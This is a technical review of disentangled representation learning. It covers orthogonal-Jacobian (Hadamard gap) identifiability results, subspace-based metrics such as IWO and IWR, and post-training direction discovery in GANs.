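A Jacobian with d columns has d(d − 1)/2 pairs of columns to check. Hadamard's inequality reduces them to one number. Treat the columns J₁, …, J_d as the edges of a slanted box and build the box up one edge at a time. The first edge has length |J₁|. Adding the second gives a parallelogram, whose area is |J₁| times the height of J₂ above J₁. Each further column multiplies the volume by its height above all the earlier ones. A height is never more than the length of the edge, so

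volume ≤ |J₁| |J₂| ⋯ |J_d|

and the two sides are equal only if every column is at right angles to all the others. The volume is the square root of det(JᵀJ), which for a square matrix is |det J|. Taking logarithms gives the Hadamard gap:

gap = Σᵢ log |Jᵢ| − ½ log det(JᵀJ) ≥ 0

A generator with two latent variables and two pixels might have Jacobian columns (2, 0) and (1, 1). Their lengths are 2 and about 1.41, with a product of about 2.83. The determinant is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2, so the gap between the log of the product and the log of the determinant is log(2.83/2), or about 0.35. These columns are 45 degrees apart, and for two columns at an angle θ, the gap equals −log sin θ.

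If the first column were ten times as long, the volume would also be ten times as large and the gap would stay at 0.35. The gap does not depend on how the variables are scaled or ordered, which is useful because neither affects whether a code is disentangled. In the earlier example of a decoder with three pixels, the gap is 0.06 for the original axes, 0.82 when they are turned by 45 degrees, and 0 when they are turned by 4.8 degrees. For a nonlinear generator, the gap varies from code to code, so Gresele and colleagues average it over the distribution of codes.

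### Which wrong codes have a positive gap

Gresele and colleagues proved that the gap can be used to detect two standard ways of building codes that are independent but wrong. One is the Darmois construction, which computes u₁ from x₁ alone and u₂ from both x₁ and x₂. In the corresponding generator, x₁ depends only on u₁, while x₂ can depend on both u₁ and u₂. The Jacobian columns therefore have the form (a, b) and (0, c), and their inner product is bc. Since c cannot be zero, the columns are orthogonal only if b is zero, which means that x₂ does not depend on u₁. If b is zero everywhere, x₁ and x₂ are independent. The average gap of the Darmois code is therefore positive whenever x₁ and x₂ are dependent.

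The other construction converts each variable to a normally distributed one, rotates the pair and converts back. Suppose two independent, uniform factors are the values of two pixels, so the true generator has a Hadamard gap of zero. At the code (0.5, 0.9), rotating the converted pair anticlockwise by 45 degrees gives new variables whose effects on the pixels are only about 47 degrees apart, and the gap is about 0.3. The gap therefore distinguishes the two codes, although their total correlation is the same. Gresele and colleagues proved that the gap distinguishes such codes only for conformal generators, which preserve all angles, and only if the rotation mixes at least one non-normal factor with others.

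They also tested the gap as a training penalty. Their model was a normalising flow, an invertible network that can compute the exact probability of each data point. They trained 50 flows at each of three penalty weights (0, 0.5 and 1) on artificial data with five and seven dimensions. Flows with weights of 0.5 and 1 recovered the sources about equally well, and both did better than the unpenalised flows. The true generators in these tests had orthogonal effects by design. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) tested generators whose effects were not orthogonal. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2023), in *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis*, summarise its result as showing that the sources can still be recovered when the violations are mild.

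Ruling out two constructions still leaves room for others, and Gresele and colleagues did not prove that orthogonality and independence identify the factors.

### How strict the condition must be

Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, assume the strictest version of the condition, local isometry, in which a small step in the code changes the image by the same distance whatever the step's direction. This means that JᵀJ = I, so the effects are orthogonal and all have length one. Their method fits a PCA around each image and joins the local results into one map, which recovers the factors up to a linear mixture. Linear ICA then undoes the mixture, as long as the factors are not normally distributed. They proved that this works with unlimited data, even if each factor has first been stretched nonlinearly.

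They tested the method on eight sets of realistic pictures from StyleGAN2, each with two factors, such as a cat's pose and the colour of its fur. On one set of cat pictures, the recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.39 for an autoencoder. The true factors were principal components of the space W, sampled evenly while everything else stayed fixed, so recovering them is easier than recovering factors from a collection of photographs. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) extends the theory to generators that are only close to a local isometry, where the factors can be recovered up to a linear transformation and a small error.

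In *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) relaxed the condition in two steps. They first allowed the common length of the effects to change from one code to another, which gives the conformal generators. These are identifiable under mild conditions if the factors are independent and at most one is normally distributed. For three or more factors, the proof uses Liouville's theorem, by which a conformal map from a space with that many dimensions to itself can only shift, rotate, rescale or invert it. This leaves few maps, and almost none of them can turn one set of independent factors into another.

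Buchholz and colleagues then allowed effects of different lengths, so that JᵀJ only has to be diagonal, and found counterexamples. One describes each point in a round three-dimensional cloud by its distance from the centre, its latitude and its longitude. These coordinates are independent and their effects are orthogonal, but the poles can go anywhere, and each choice gives a different code with the same two properties. The researchers do not regard this as a general obstacle, because few datasets are perfectly round and the code breaks down at the edge of its range. At a pole, for example, every longitude gives the same point.

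They could prove only local identifiability. If the generator is known near the edge of the latent domain, no gradual deformation of the interior can preserve both the distribution of the data and the orthogonality of the effects. Without the orthogonality condition, infinitely many such deformations preserve the data distribution, such as rotating the codes around a point by an angle that depends on their distance from it. The result does not rule out a completely different orthogonal code that no gradual deformation can reach.

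| Generator | Condition | Result, for independent factors |
|---|---|---|
| Local isometry | JᵀJ = I | Recoverable if the factors are non-normal (Horan and colleagues) |
| Conformal | JᵀJ = λ(z)²I | Identifiable with at most one normal factor (Buchholz and colleagues) |
| Orthogonal effects | JᵀJ diagonal | Locally identifiable (Buchholz and colleagues) |
| Volume-preserving | det J = 1 | Not identifiable, even locally (Buchholz and colleagues) |

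Ghosh and colleagues addressed a different question, which is why anyone should expect real effects to be orthogonal. They drew the effects of d factors on m pixel values independently, with every direction equally likely. For a linear generator with m much larger than d, the probability that the Hadamard gap exceeds δ is then at most

d² exp(−κ(m − 1)δ²/d²)

where κ is a constant. They proved a similar bound for nonlinear generators assembled from linear pieces. In a colour picture 512 pixels on a side, two random directions are typically within a tenth of a degree of a right angle. Real effects are not random directions, though. Stronger light and paler skin both brighten the same broad patches of a face, and adding pixels does not make those patches overlap less.

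### Orthogonality alone fixes nothing

The simplest generator outputs its code unchanged, g(z) = z. With two standard normal variables, the "images" form a round cloud in the plane. The Jacobian is the identity matrix, so the effects are orthogonal and the gap is zero. Rotating the latent axes by any angle makes the Jacobian a rotation matrix, whose columns are also orthogonal, and leaves the cloud the same. Every pair of perpendicular axes therefore passes the test. The variables are also independent along every such pair, so independence can't distinguish the original axes either.

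Effects of unequal strength would break this tie. If the columns were (2, 0) and (0, 1), turning the axes by 45 degrees would change them to (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71), which are not orthogonal because their inner product is −1.5. But requiring orthogonal effects works only if the codes are also constrained, here to a standard normal distribution. Simon and colleagues point out that if the codes can have any distribution, the identity map can reproduce any dataset. Each pixel is then its own factor, with perfectly orthogonal effects, even though the model has learned nothing.

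### The 2026 theorem

Simon and colleagues proved that factors with orthogonal effects are identifiable under the following conditions:

- **Orthogonal effects.** The Jacobian columns are orthogonal at every code.
- **No purely joint variation.** For any two codes that describe the same images, let the matrix R record the angles between their effect directions. If all derivatives of R with respect to each single variable are zero at some point, then all its mixed derivatives are zero there too.
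- **Regularity.** The generator is invertible and analytic, which means that its behaviour in any small region determines it everywhere. It also remains well behaved when a factor reaches the end of its range.
- **A condition on the codes.** Either the factors are independent and at most one is normal, or they have bounded ranges and every combination of their values can occur.

Any two such codes for the same images therefore contain the same factors, though the factors may be in a different order and each may be stretched or reversed. The regularity condition excludes the latitude and longitude codes, because longitude has no effect at a pole.

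Requiring every combination of factor values to be possible is a much weaker condition than requiring the factors to be independent. Hair length and gender meet it, since both men and women can have hair of any length, even if some combinations are rare. Simon and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature, which are correlated in nature, although a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm. Age and beard length fail the condition because toddlers don't have beards. An object's orientation also fails if the object can turn through a full circle, because both ends of the range give the same picture. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) makes a broader objection of this kind to invertible models, and treats disentanglement as a local question about how a single data point varies.

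The proof compares two codes, u and v, that meet all the conditions, and shows that they must agree:

1. Stretch each variable separately so that both codes fill a cube. This changes the lengths of the effects but not their directions, so R stays the same.
2. The map from u to v now takes one cube smoothly onto the other. It must send faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners.
3. On a face, one variable of u is at the end of its range, and so is one variable of v. The effect of each is at right angles to the same face in image space, so the two effects have the same direction, up to sign.
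4. An edge is where d − 1 faces meet. On it, d − 1 pairs of directions match, which forces the last pair to match as well. R therefore only reorders the directions or reverses their signs. It can't switch gradually from one reordering to another, so it is constant along the edge.
5. At a corner, edges run in all d directions, so every derivative of R with respect to a single variable is zero. By the second condition, all mixed derivatives are zero too. Since R is analytic, it is constant everywhere, and each variable of v depends on only one variable of u.

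If the factors are independent but unbounded, a fixed rotation can remain after these steps. The ICA theorem rules out this rotation if at most one factor is normally distributed.

The second condition does more work than its short statement suggests. Suppose u₁ and u₂ each run from 0 to 1, and define a second code by

v₁ = u₁ − 0.1 sin(πu₁) cos(πu₂)

v₂ = u₂ + 0.1 cos(πu₁) sin(πu₂)

This code also fills the unit square, but it is entangled with the first because changing u₂ from 0.25 to 0.75 while u₁ stays at 0.25 moves v₁ from 0.20 to 0.30. A short calculation shows that if the effects of u₁ and u₂ are orthogonal, with squared lengths 1 − 0.1π cos(πu₁) cos(πu₂) and 1 + 0.1π cos(πu₁) cos(πu₂), the effects of v₁ and v₂ are also orthogonal at every point. By Nash's embedding theorem, some generator has these effects if there are enough pixels.

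Both codes have orthogonal effects and allow every combination, so the theorem would be false without the second condition. The condition excludes this pair because their effect directions agree along every edge of the square and differ only inside it, where both variables have moved. Simon and colleagues justify the condition by arguing that such a joint effect would be a mechanism belonging to no factor. But the condition compares two codes, so it rules out u and v both being right but doesn't identify which one is wrong.

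The theorem is consistent with the proof by Locatello and colleagues that images alone cannot identify independent factors. In that proof, the decoder that undoes the entangling usually has a positive Hadamard gap, as in the example with effects 47 degrees apart, and Simon and colleagues exclude such decoders by assumption. That assumption is the kind of inductive bias that the earlier proof shows is necessary, so "without compromises" in the 2026 paper's title is too strong.

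### Seven hundred and twenty flows

Simon and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with 3, 6 or 9 factors. The factors were either independent and uniform, or strongly dependent but with every combination possible. The dependent factors came from passing random numbers through an untrained flow, typically with 25% uniform samples mixed in so that no region was empty. The generators were either conformal or of a more general kind in which the factors have orthogonal effects. For each of these twelve settings, the researchers trained 30 flows with the Hadamard gap as a penalty and 30 without it, 720 models in total.

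All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. Those with the penalty often recovered them almost perfectly, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. The averages for six independent factors show a typical difference.

| Score | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with the true factors | 0.71 | 0.96 |
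| MIG | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| DCI completeness | 0.15 | 0.89 |

The results for dependent factors matter most, because a method that relies on independence has no reason to succeed there. Recovery was worse with nine factors. Simon and colleagues attribute most failures to training that gets stuck with the latent domain folded onto itself, which leaves the effects orthogonal locally but distorts the code overall. An extra penalty on points near the boundary helps but requires some knowledge of the domain's shape.

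These experiments show that training can find a code with orthogonal effects when one exists. They can't show that the factors in photographs have orthogonal effects, because every generator in the study was built to have them. Nor did the flows work on images: each data point had only as many values as there were factors, so nine at most. The method computes the full Jacobian at every training step, which Simon and colleagues consider too expensive for images. (They also report a separate experiment on image VAEs.)

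### Two lamps

The statistical and geometric definitions give different answers when independent sources have overlapping effects. Suppose a desk lamp evenly brightens the left half of a scene, a ceiling light evenly brightens all of it, and their dimmers are set independently. Their effects on the image overlap on the left half, so they are 45 degrees apart (cosine √½) rather than orthogonal.

Choose the strengths so that each dimmer setting has variance 1 and each effect has length 1. In the plane that contains both effects, the desk lamp acts along (1, 0) and the ceiling light along (0.71, 0.71). The covariance matrix of the pictures is the sum of each effect's outer product with itself:

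C = [1.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5]

The covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 1.71 and 0.29, with eigenvectors at 22.5 and 112.5 degrees. PCA returns these eigenvectors as its axes, and neither matches the direction of a single lamp. The first lies halfway between the two lamps' directions and measures the sum of the dimmer settings. The second measures their difference.

ICA finds both lamps if at most one of the dimmers has a normal distribution. The generator it recovers has a Hadamard gap of 0.35, while the PCA code has a gap of zero. Penalising the gap heavily would therefore favour the PCA code, even if the lamps are the right answer.

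On the geometric view, the lamps are not distinct factors of the picture, because their effects overlap. Half of the ceiling light's effect, measured by squared length, lies in the same direction as the desk lamp's, so turning up the ceiling light partly reproduces the desk lamp's effect. The dimmers describe how the room is lit, and a description of the picture need not use the same controls. Someone retouching the photograph might well prefer one control for the left half and another for the right, whose effects are orthogonal because they change different pixels.

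This reply is consistent, but it causes problems when combined with the other conditions of the 2026 theorem. If the dimmer settings are uniform, the three codes compare as follows.

| Code | Independent | Orthogonal effects | All combinations occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp, ceiling light | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sum, difference (PCA) | No | Yes | No |
| Left brightness, right brightness | No | Yes | No |

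No other code meets all the theorem's conditions either. The possible pictures form a parallelogram with corners of 45 and 135 degrees. In a code that met the conditions, two latent variables would change the image along the edges at each corner, and their effects would be orthogonal, so every corner would have to be 90 degrees. If the lamps are not distinct factors, then these pictures have no factors by the theorem's standard.

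The answer also depends on how the picture is framed. If the desk lamp lights a fraction p of the picture, the cosine between the two effects is √p. Pulling the camera back until the lamp lights a tenth of the frame instead of half widens the angle from 45 to 72 degrees, and at a hundredth of the frame it is 84 degrees. The same two lamps would go from entangled to nearly distinct factors, even though neither lamp had changed. This counts against defining factors by orthogonality, though orthogonality may still be a good rule of thumb for effects that rarely overlap.

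Matthes and colleagues treat orthogonal Jacobians as one of several criteria for defining factors by their effects, and observe that independent mechanisms have no universal definition comparable to statistical independence. Their strictest criterion requires factors to change entirely separate pixels, which would select left and right brightness here. Other criteria allow some overlap but require the correct code to change the fewest pixels per variable. Matthes and colleagues proved that these criteria can identify factors, or groups of latent variables that belong together, without assuming independence.

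Orthogonality may work better as a preference than as a strict rule. Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, conjecture that generators with exactly orthogonal effects and independent codes cannot fit every dataset, so they use the Hadamard gap as an adjustable penalty. They estimated the gap from random samples, which allowed them to train flows on small celebrity photographs with up to 12,288 values each. Up to 150 features reappeared when they retrained the model from a different random start, compared with at most 16 for tuned variants of the β-VAE and none for ordinary flows.

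That is the best evidence so far that orthogonality can determine the axes for real images, but it is weaker evidence that those axes are the right ones. Galperin and Köthe also prove that their method reduces to PCA when the generator is linear. With the two lamps, it would then place its axes at 22.5 and 112.5 degrees on every run.

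## The subspace view: orthogonal factors need not lie on the axes

A method can place its axes in the same way on every run and still not align them with the factors, as would happen with the two lamps. The subspace view treats a rotated code as equal to an aligned one, because a rotation loses no information and preserves every angle in latent space. On this view, a test should check only whether different factors occupy subspaces at right angles. The code for the ball passes this test even after a 45-degree rotation, which reduces its MIG and DCI disentanglement scores to zero.

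### Factors as transformations

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) provides the theory behind this view. It defines factors by transformations, such as moving an object or changing its colour. Its example is a grid on which a single object can move horizontally or vertically and change colour in steps around a colour wheel. If the object moves off one edge, it reappears at the opposite edge. The transformations form a group, so any two combine into another and each has an inverse that undoes it. This group splits into three subgroups: horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes.

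Write f(w) for the code of a world state w. The code is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets three conditions:

- Each transformation g of the world has a counterpart that acts on codes.
- f(g·w) = g·f(w), so encoding the transformed object gives the same result as encoding the original object and then applying the counterpart.
- The latent space splits into one subspace per subgroup, and each subspace changes only under its own subgroup.

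A subspace can have any number of dimensions and any axes. A stricter, linear version of the definition requires each change to the object to act on the code as a matrix, and some factors then need more than one latent variable. Suppose the grid has seven columns and wraps around, so that seven steps to the right return the object to its starting point. With one latent variable, a linear step multiplies the variable by some number a, and a⁷ must equal 1. The only real solution is a = 1, which leaves the code unchanged. With two variables, column x can have the code (cos(2πx/7), sin(2πx/7)), and each step rotates the code by about 51 degrees. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) proves that, under this linear definition, an object with two such wraparound coordinates needs at least four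 latent variables.

Rotations about the three spatial axes need a shared subspace because their order matters. Turning a book by 90 degrees about one axis and then about another leaves it in a different orientation from making the same turns in the opposite order. The group of rotations therefore doesn't split into one subgroup per axis, and Higgins and colleagues conclude that no code can disentangle the three. The shared subspace can still be separate from the subspace for colour.

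In *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation*, Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2020) measured how a code of this kind performs on ordinary disentanglement scores. They tested ForwardVAE on pictures of a disc on a wraparound canvas. This model, from Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, learns from pairs of images taken before and after a known move, and fits a matrix to each move. Painter and colleagues also introduced an independence score, which compares the directions in which horizontal and vertical moves shift the code and is 1 when these directions are always at right angles. ForwardVAE scored 0.989, while the averages for six VAEs trained without the moves ranged from 0.54 to 0.89. Its DCI disentanglement was 0.96, and none of the others averaged more than 0.22. But its MIG was only 0.021, the lowest of the seven models, because two variables share the information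 about each coordinate.

Knowing the moves matters because still images alone cannot determine how the symmetries act, as Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove. For example, if an object cycles through red, green and blue, a set of still images looks the same as it would if the order were red, blue, green. The definition also takes the split into subgroups as given. A code that mixes horizontal and vertical position is entangled if these are two subgroups, but not if position counts as one. *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025) learns part of this structure for images by training a mask that separates the latent dimensions a transformation changes from those it leaves alone. Swapping the two parts between pictures of aeroplanes gave new combinations of orientation and background.

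### Why right angles

The symmetry-based definition requires separate subspaces but does not restrict the angles between them. Skewing the whole latent space would change those angles and still keep the subspaces separate. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) accordingly scores codes without measuring angles. It undoes the known transformation in each code and measures how far the results scatter, since a perfect code would always return to the same point. This requires a known group. Geyer and colleagues wanted a score for factors with no obvious group structure, so they used orthogonality instead.

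One argument for the subspace view uses circles that vary in size and shade. One code stores size and shade on its two axes, and a second is a rotated copy of the first. In a third, one factor lies close to an axis but the other leans towards it, so the two are not orthogonal, and the code cannot represent the largest light circles or the smallest dark ones. Standard scores rank the third code above the second because it is partly aligned with the axes, although the second is better for predicting size and shade.

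The missing circles explain some of that difference, but non-orthogonal directions can make the recovered factors less accurate even when no circles are missing. Suppose a unit change in either factor moves the code by one unit, and the angle between the two directions is θ. A linear model can still recover both factors exactly from a noiseless code, but if the code is noisy, the error in each factor is 1/sin θ times what it would be at right angles. The error is twice as large at 30 degrees but only 15% larger at 60 degrees, so orthogonality is useful, but small departures from it do little harm.

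### Generative component analysis

To measure the angles between factors, one first has to find their subspaces. A latent direction is irrelevant to a factor if moving any code along it leaves the factor unchanged. The factor's subspace consists of the directions at right angles to all the irrelevant ones. Generative component analysis (GCA), the method that Geyer and colleagues devised, finds this subspace separately for each labelled factor. For a code with ten latent variables, it works as follows:

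1. **Shrink the code.** A matrix W₉ turns the ten numbers into nine, W₈ turns the nine into eight, and so on down to one. These projections are linear, so each step discards exactly one direction.
2. **Predict the factor at every size.** Ten neural networks predict the factor, one from the full code and one from each shorter version. The matrices train together with the networks, so they learn to discard the least useful direction first.
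3. **Compare the losses.** Let Eₗ be the prediction loss with l numbers, E₀ the loss from always guessing the average, and E_min the lowest loss reached. The importance of direction l is αₗ = (Eₗ₋₁ − Eₗ)/(E₀ − E_min), its share of the total improvement.
4. **Build the basis.** The least important direction, b₁₀, is the one that W₉ discards. The next, b₉, is at right angles to b₁₀ and vanishes once W₈ has acted as well. Continuing in this way leaves b₁, the most important direction. All have length one and are mutually orthogonal.

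In one test, a factor depended equally on five of ten latent variables. The loss stayed near zero while at least five numbers remained, then rose by about 20% of E₀ for each additional number removed. GCA therefore gave five directions an importance of about 0.2 each.

The projections are linear, but the networks can be nonlinear, so GCA can handle a factor such as the sum of two squared latent variables. GCA finds the directions on which a factor depends, but moving along one of them may change other factors too. One can move within the subspace for hair length without turning the head only if that subspace is orthogonal to the one for head pose.

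### Importance-weighted orthogonality and rank

Importance-weighted orthogonality (IWO) compares the bases of two factors, j and k:

IWO(j, k) = 1 − Σₗ Σₘ √(αₗ⁽ʲ⁾ αₘ⁽ᵏ⁾) (bₗ⁽ʲ⁾ · bₘ⁽ᵏ⁾)²

The IWO score for a whole code is the average over pairs of factors. If each factor has a single direction, both importances are 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the directions. IWO is then 1 at 90 degrees, 0.75 at 60 degrees and 0 at 0 degrees.

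Even random directions can have a high IWO. For two random directions in a ten-dimensional space, the squared cosine averages 0.1, so IWO averages 0.9. One way to judge a score is to compare it with the scores of arbitrary subspaces. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) does this with a subspace version of DCI disentanglement, using 20 random partitions of the same latent dimensions. The paper presents a VAE that divides signals into frequency bands, and notes that orthogonal subspaces need not correspond to the factors. The VAE's subspaces generally scored higher than the random partitions, but those of one variant did not.

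The importance weights matter when two factors share a subspace but differ in how important each direction is. Suppose both factors occupy the same plane. One has importances of 0.9 and 0.1 along the plane's two axes, and the other has 0.1 and 0.9. The overlap would be complete without the weights, but with them IWO is 1 − (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.4.

Importance-weighted rank (IWR) measures how many dimensions a factor needs. For a code with L latent variables,

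IWR(j) = 1 + Σₗ αₗ⁽ʲ⁾ log_L αₗ⁽ʲ⁾

IWR is 1 if the factor depends on only one direction and 0 if its importance is spread evenly over all L dimensions. A factor that depends equally on two of ten dimensions has an IWR of 1 − log₁₀ 2, or 0.70. IWR is similar to DCI completeness, but it counts dimensions along the factor's own directions instead of the axes.

Geyer and colleagues first checked GCA on artificial codes with known subspaces. They drew ten normally distributed latent variables and made five factors, each a polynomial in its own pair. They then randomly rotated the code. In another setting, each factor depended on five variables and shared an average of two with every other factor, so the correct IWO was 0.6.

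| Latent variables per factor | Rotated | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness | IWO | IWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, none shared | No | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 2, none shared | Yes | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 5, some shared | No | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 5, some shared | Yes | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.31 |

GCA recovered the right values whether or not the code was rotated. By definition, rotation doesn't change IWO if the subspaces are known, so this result tests the estimation procedure. It doesn't show that a rotated code is as useful as an aligned one.

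### Two thousand one hundred and sixty codes

To test usefulness, Geyer and colleagues scored the codes of 2,160 VAEs. They used the same six kinds of VAE that Locatello and colleagues had trained, on six of the same datasets, with six penalty strengths and ten random seeds. They then used random forests, logistic regression and neural networks to predict the factors from each code. For each kind of VAE on each dataset, they averaged the results over the seeds and correlated each score with prediction performance across the six penalty strengths. The averages of the 36 correlations are as follows.

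| Model that uses the code | DCI disentanglement | MIG | IWO | IWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Neural network | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

IWO best predicted the performance of logistic regression and neural networks, but DCI disentanglement was the better predictor for random forests in 23 of the 36 combinations. On the room pictures, DCI disentanglement had an average correlation of 0.88 with random-forest performance, compared with 0.13 for IWO. A random forest compares one latent variable at a time with a threshold, so it needs only a few comparisons for a factor that lies along an axis but many for one that runs diagonally. A rotated code is therefore less suitable for random forests than an aligned one.

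Even where IWO does well on average, the individual correlations are unreliable. Each is calculated from only six points, so it has to reach about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. With neural networks, IWO's correlations ranged from −0.86 to 1.00, and their average was negative on the coloured version of the flat shapes.

Predicting the factors is also close to what GCA does, which may favour IWO. In a more independent test, a network had to outline a shape against a busy background using only the code. The average correlation was 0.38 for IWO and 0.58 for IWR, compared with 0.03 for DCI disentanglement. These results support the new scores, but they come from only one dataset, and IWO's correlation for β-TCVAE codes was −0.65.

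### Angles or information

Another possible explanation for IWO's success is how it handles unexplained loss. When a code doesn't fully determine a factor, Geyer and colleagues spread the unexplained loss evenly over all the latent dimensions, so that a code can't score well by leaving out most of the information about the factor. With ten dimensions, the importance of direction l becomes (Eₗ₋₁ − Eₗ + E_min/10)/E₀.

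The adjustment can have a large effect. Suppose two factors lie along orthogonal directions, but the code removes only half of the baseline loss for each. The main direction of each factor then has an importance of 0.55 and the other nine have 0.05 each, which gives an IWO of 0.27 even though the angle is still 90 degrees. IWO therefore measures both how orthogonal the subspaces are and how much information the code contains, and either could explain why it predicts performance.

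Geyer and colleagues also tested orthogonality without the importance weights. Its average correlation with performance was 0.35 for logistic regression and 0.21 for random forests, compared with 0.66 and 0.50 for IWO. They conclude that unweighted orthogonality is "a questionable contender at best" as a measure of quality. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of missing information from the weights' other effects, but it does show that orthogonality alone is a poor guide to performance.

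Research on visual puzzles suggests that the information in a code matters more than whether its factors lie on the axes. Van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, 2019) trained 3,600 reasoning models on the codes of 360 disentangling models and found that disentangled codes led to faster learning from fewer examples. Nai, Wen and colleagues (*Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, 2024) repeated the experiment with 360 VAEs and 360 models trained by BYOL, a general-purpose method not designed for disentanglement. Each puzzle showed a three-by-three grid with one picture missing and six candidates to fill the gap.

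The best BYOL codes did slightly better than the best VAE codes, although they were much less disentangled. On the room pictures, the best average accuracy with one type of reasoning network was 87.1% for BYOL and 84.8% for the VAEs. Among the VAE codes in that test, puzzle performance had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how accurately logistic regression could predict the factors, and 0.11 with DCI disentanglement. When Nai and colleagues compared codes with similar logistic-regression accuracy, disentanglement helped only a little, mainly early in training.

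These results support the claim that factors need not lie on the axes. But they also weaken the case for replacing alignment with orthogonality, because the puzzle models may need only a code from which the factors are easy to read. Nai and colleagues did not measure IWO, so we can't tell from their study whether orthogonality would still help when information is held equal.

### Labels, curves and single variables

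Like MIG and DCI, GCA needs the true value of every factor for many images. Geyer and colleagues repeated part of their study on the toy photographs with a tenth of the data. The correlations between IWO and performance hardly changed for codes from the β-VAE and β-TCVAE, but changed considerably for two other kinds of VAE.

The result can also depend on which factors are labelled. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit with four measurable properties: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and voltage is current times resistance, so two numbers describe the whole circuit. A code with only those two numbers can't give the four factors mutually orthogonal subspaces, because a plane has at most two mutually orthogonal directions. A longer code that stored all four separately could have an IWO of 1 without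 containing any more information.

Some methods look for subspaces without labels. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) begins with small subspaces of equal size and rotates the latent space to bring neighbouring points closer together within each one. If two subspaces still share too much information, it merges them. The method found the correct subspaces in toy models that represented separate groups of features in orthogonal subspaces. *SplitJEPA* (2026) uses two subspaces, one for what stays the same and one for what varies. It proves that learning recovers each subspace up to its own rotation or reflection, under assumptions that include a distance-preserving map. This guarantee doesn't cover individual axes, so it shouldn't be tested with a score that requires factors to align with them.

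GCA is also limited to linear subspaces. Suppose a code stores a ball's horizontal and vertical position, and the labels are its distance and angle from the centre. Both labels depend on both latent variables, so each factor's subspace is the whole plane. But moving the ball along a straight line from the centre changes its distance without changing its angle. The direction of that line depends on the ball's position, so a fixed subspace can't represent it.

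The subspace view gives up much of what made disentanglement attractive. When a code is aligned with the axes, someone can change one latent variable at a time and see what each does. If the code is rotated, every variable may change everything at once, and the user can't learn from a high IWO which combinations to try. Geyer and colleagues reply that using a disentangled code requires some knowledge of the factors anyway, if only to find out which variable encodes which factor, and that this knowledge is enough to rotate an orthogonal code until its subspaces line up with the axes. This is a reasonable answer for anyone who has labels, but looking at ten traversals and naming them takes far less work than labelling a training set.

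### Directions from labels

The basis that GCA produces can also be used to control individual factors. Geyer and colleagues showed this on a β-VAE trained on the room pictures. Moving along the most important direction for each factor mostly changed that factor alone, but the latent variable that DCI picked out for floor colour also changed the viewing angle, and the one for wall colour also changed the floor.

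Labels are even more useful for models whose training does not favor aligning factors with the axes. The adversarial autoencoder and the WAE-MMD, two relatives of the VAE, match the overall distribution of codes to the prior, without the diagonal posterior of an ordinary VAE. If the prior is an isotropic Gaussian, rotating all the codes does not change how well they match it. A low score along the axes of such a model may therefore mean only that the factors lie in other directions. A statistical method from 2025 addresses this by searching in any direction for the latent vectors that represent the known factors, then assessing disentanglement along those vectors. In tests on two datasets, this worked better than assuming that the factors lie on the axes.

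## The after-training view: directions can be extracted from an ordinary GAN

Researchers can use labels to find useful directions even in models that were not trained to align factors with the latent axes. A GAN trained only to make realistic portraits must represent pose, age and lighting somehow, so its latent space may already contain directions that change them. On the after-training view, researchers can therefore look for these directions in the trained model instead of adding a term to the training objective.

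Searching for directions after training has practical advantages. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, observe that generators trained to be disentangled often make worse and less varied pictures than ordinary ones, whereas a search leaves the generator unchanged. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, add that hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model such as BigGAN, which generates pictures in the 1,000 categories of ImageNet.

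The distribution of the random codes is the same in every direction, so it can't be used to choose one. Härkönen and colleagues point out that the axes are no better than random directions. A random direction usually changes several things at once. Finding useful directions therefore requires other information, which can come from labels, from the generator's weights, from its internal activations or from the pictures it makes.

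### Boundaries learned from labels

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, used labels. Their method, InterFaceGAN, looks for five attributes: pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. They applied it to PGGAN, a GAN that makes celebrity portraits from codes of 512 numbers, as follows:

1. Generate 500,000 portraits from random codes, and score each one for the five attributes with a classifier trained on labelled photographs.
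2. For each attribute, keep the 10,000 portraits with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
3. Use 70% of these to train a linear support vector machine, which finds a flat boundary between the codes of the two groups.
4. Take the boundary's normal n, the unit vector at right angles to it, as the direction for that attribute.

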